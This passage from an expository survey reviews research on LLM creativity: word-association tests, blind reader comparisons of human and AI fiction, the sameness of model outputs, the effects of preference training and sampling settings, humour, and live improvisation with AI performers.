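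*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) demonstrates a more basic problem with the test. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary outscored every LLM tested. People find it hard to choose words at random, so a high score is better evidence of creativity in a person than in a machine. In the researchers' own version of the test, the words must also relate to a cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's words included "harmony", "coalition" and "separation". Smaller models often combined variety and relevance best, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and varied less.

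### Fiction judged blind

Researchers can ask readers to compare fiction by an LLM with fiction by a person. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American postgraduate creative writing programmes. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each passage, they received 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the content.

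The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same material in a prompt. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the original passages that the writers had to emulate. The 28 writers and another 516 college-educated readers then judged pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an LLM, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the LLM's passage.

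| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted LLMs, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted LLMs, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, better written | 58% | 70% |

The paper's headline results are odds ratios, and the percentages for prompted LLMs are converted from them. Odds ratios can make a preference sound stronger than it is. For example, the odds ratio of 8.16 for trained writers' verdicts on the fine-tuned model's style means they chose the model in about three pairs out of four. Their preference on quality was slight, with a plausible range of 52% to 63%. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about individual passages, so their averages combine very different tastes.

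Fine-tuning seems to have helped by removing signs that an LLM wrote the text, particularly clichés. A detection program identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained writers tended to reject those the program rated most likely to be AI-generated, while general readers didn't mind them.

The outline supplied the content of each passage, so the models only had to express someone else's idea well. Their success doesn't answer Lovelace's objection or contradict Frey and Osborne's forecast that AI would recombine existing ideas. The human writers also had to imitate another author instead of using their own voice, and 450 words are too few to test whether a plot is coherent.

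The three LLMs date from 2024. Newer ones may be able to please general readers without fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a blind quiz in The New York Times in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's passages. However, the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the AI had also selected the human passages. FlowingData (2026), a site about statistics and data visualisation, adds that such short passages don't require sustained coherence.

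Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had participants rate whole stories. According to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine*, participants rated three stories by ChatGPT as better and more absorbing than three from literary journals. With 2,587 participants across three experiments, the ratings of these six stories should be reliable, but six stories are too few to represent fiction in general. Readers also gave higher ratings to stories labeled "human", whoever wrote them. Readers who prefer an LLM's story in a blind test may therefore like it less once they know an LLM wrote it.

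Readers often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a story. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that Sears and Weisberg's participants did about as well as chance when they had to pick the human story from a pair. The article also reports that readers accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. A detection tool supported the accusations, but the publisher's own check was inconclusive.

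LLMs cannot replace human judges of creative writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people who didn't know which stories came from an LLM rated human and LLM stories about the same on 9 of 11 aspects of creativity, and slightly preferred the LLM stories on the other two. An LLM judge strongly favoured the LLM stories. Developers who rely on such a judge will overestimate how much readers prefer LLM stories.

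### The same answer for everyone

Suppose 100 students ask an LLM for a story idea and 60 of them get a lonely lighthouse keeper. Each story may be better than the student would have written alone, but the class's stories will be more alike. Doshi and Hauser described this pattern in 2024 in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*.

Researchers measure sameness much as they score the ten words. A program turns each whole answer into a list of numbers, then averages the similarity over all pairs of answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each LLM to each of 100 open questions based on real users' requests. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8.

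Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, two versions of Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Asking several LLMs for fresh ideas may therefore be little better than asking one.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to one question share a topic and usually a format, so they count as similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. But the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all the similarity.

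Jiang and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues both asked models for a metaphor about time. In the answers Jiang's team collected from 43 models, 90.2% compared time to a river. Schaeffer's team got a river in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models, but some of those models listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river, so the newer models are only slightly more varied, if at all. Two people who each received a single metaphor would both get a river 72% of the time (0.851 × 0.851). Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer's team tried, so the problem is probably milder for other topics.

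Neither team compared the models with people, but Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' word lists allow such a comparison. The word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-Turbo's lists, and "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's. The most common word among people was "car", in 1.4% of lists. GPT-4 could repeat itself and still score high because the task scores each list separately. The human lists came from thousands of people, whereas the GPT-4 lists came from a single model with no memory of its earlier attempts. But when thousands of people use that model, they get the same repetition.

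### How preference training may narrow the choice

Developers commonly train LLMs to give the replies that people prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a river metaphor and 40% prefer a glacier, and that the model at first produces each equally often. In a simplified account of this training, the odds of a river become

(60/40)<sup>k</sup>

where k is larger the harder the developers push the model towards high-scoring replies. With k = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives a river 60% of the time and matches the raters. With k = 10, the odds are about 58 to 1. The glacier has almost disappeared, even though four raters in ten liked it better.

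This kind of narrowing would harm people with unusual tastes the most. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of answers, and found that automatic judges matched human ratings less well when those people disagreed with each other. Such judges include the scoring models that developers use in preference training.

Some evidence suggests that later training contributes to the sameness. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models at successive stages of training and found that post-training, the stages after a model has learned to continue text, made their stories more predictable. This doesn't isolate the cause, because post-training involves more than training on preferences. A model that has only learned to continue text also has a reason to favour the typical answer.

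Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, can make output more varied. This reduced repetition in GPT-4's word lists, but very high temperatures tend to produce nonsense. Min-p sampling tries to prevent that by ruling out words that are much less likely than the most likely one. When Jiang and colleagues used it with a high temperature, the share of similarities above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%, but much of the similarity remained.

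Schaeffer and colleagues reliably increased variety by changing only the prompt. Anyone can do this with an existing model, whereas only developers can change its training. But Jiang and colleagues object that such methods leave the work to users, and a user who doesn't know to ask for something unusual will probably still get the river. Variety also isn't valuable in itself, as the random nouns showed.

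*LLM Review* (2026) tests a more elaborate method for writing science fiction. LLMs comment on one another's drafts, then revise their own separately so that they are less likely to produce similar stories. However, GPT-4o gave the quality scores, and readers might not agree with them.

### Explaining and writing jokes

A joke usually needs an unexpected turn, which may be difficult for a model that tends towards likely answers. LLMs have struggled even to recognise good jokes. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which they did much worse than people at picking the funniest caption from The New Yorker's cartoon contest. One of these studies used 250 million ratings from the public.

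Explaining a joke is easier to test, because an explanation can be wrong. In *Humor in Pixels* (2025), participants chose the best of seven explanations, one by a person and six by AI models, for each of 70 online comics. They picked the human explanation for 48 comics, compared with about 10 expected if all seven had been equally good. The models tended to give general reasons, such as that something was unexpected, even when the comic was funny for a different reason.

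*HumorGen* (2026) tested whether models could write jokes about news headlines. Three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, and all three agreed on only 31.7% of them, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. An LLM judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs. Weak punchlines were the most common fault in the losing jokes (69%), followed by clichés (65%).

People agree so little about what is funny that a small trial can't reliably show which of two systems is funnier. It is also unclear how much newer models have improved, since picking a caption, explaining a comic and writing a joke are different skills. A model that has learned what most people find funny could still bore a particular audience.

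### Live improvisation

Improvising actors make up a scene as they go. One actor might make an offer, such as announcing that the dentist is a horse, and the others should accept it and build on it. They also need good timing, and can get a laugh with a callback, which brings back a detail from earlier in the show. The other actors and the audience don't follow a script, so an AI performer can't prepare for what they do.

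Piotr Mirowski, Kory Mathewson, Boyd Branch and colleagues have put language models on stage for years. In *Improbotics* (2018), Mathewson and Mirowski had improvisers perform with a program and fill in a questionnaire. The performers were satisfied overall but found the experience only moderately realistic. The London performers had rehearsed most, and they rated their own skill with the system highest but its realism lowest. The Edmonton performers had rehearsed only once and had the most trouble concentrating on the performance instead of the equipment. Practice seems to have made people better at working with the program without making it seem more like a real partner.

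Audiences thought the performers had more control over events than the performers felt they had. This suggests that skilled improvisers can hide a program's mistakes, so a show's success may be due mainly to them. In *Collaborative Storytelling with Human Actors and AI Narrators* (2021), a program narrated the story and people acted it out. This arrangement also leaves much of the work to the actors, who can give meaning to an odd line through their voice and movements.

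The *Improbotics* questionnaire covered control, realism and the equipment. It had no separate questions about timing, callbacks or absurd offers, so it can't show which of these caused the most trouble. Both stage studies used language models much weaker than today's. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of comedy systems for live performance, lists later work by the same researchers, including an evaluation of LLMs with professional comedians.

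Experiments outside the theatre suggest where current systems might have trouble. After the persuasion experiments, writing speed no longer seems to be the main obstacle to good timing. But a performer also has to hear when the audience has stopped laughing, which a text-only model can't do. A model that neglects the middle of a conversation, as those in Laban and colleagues' tests did, may miss the material for a callback. A model that favours probable messages, as GPT-4 did with the cipher, might treat the horse as an ordinary dentist. These predictions are based on older models working alone through text, and only new trials with a live audience can test them.
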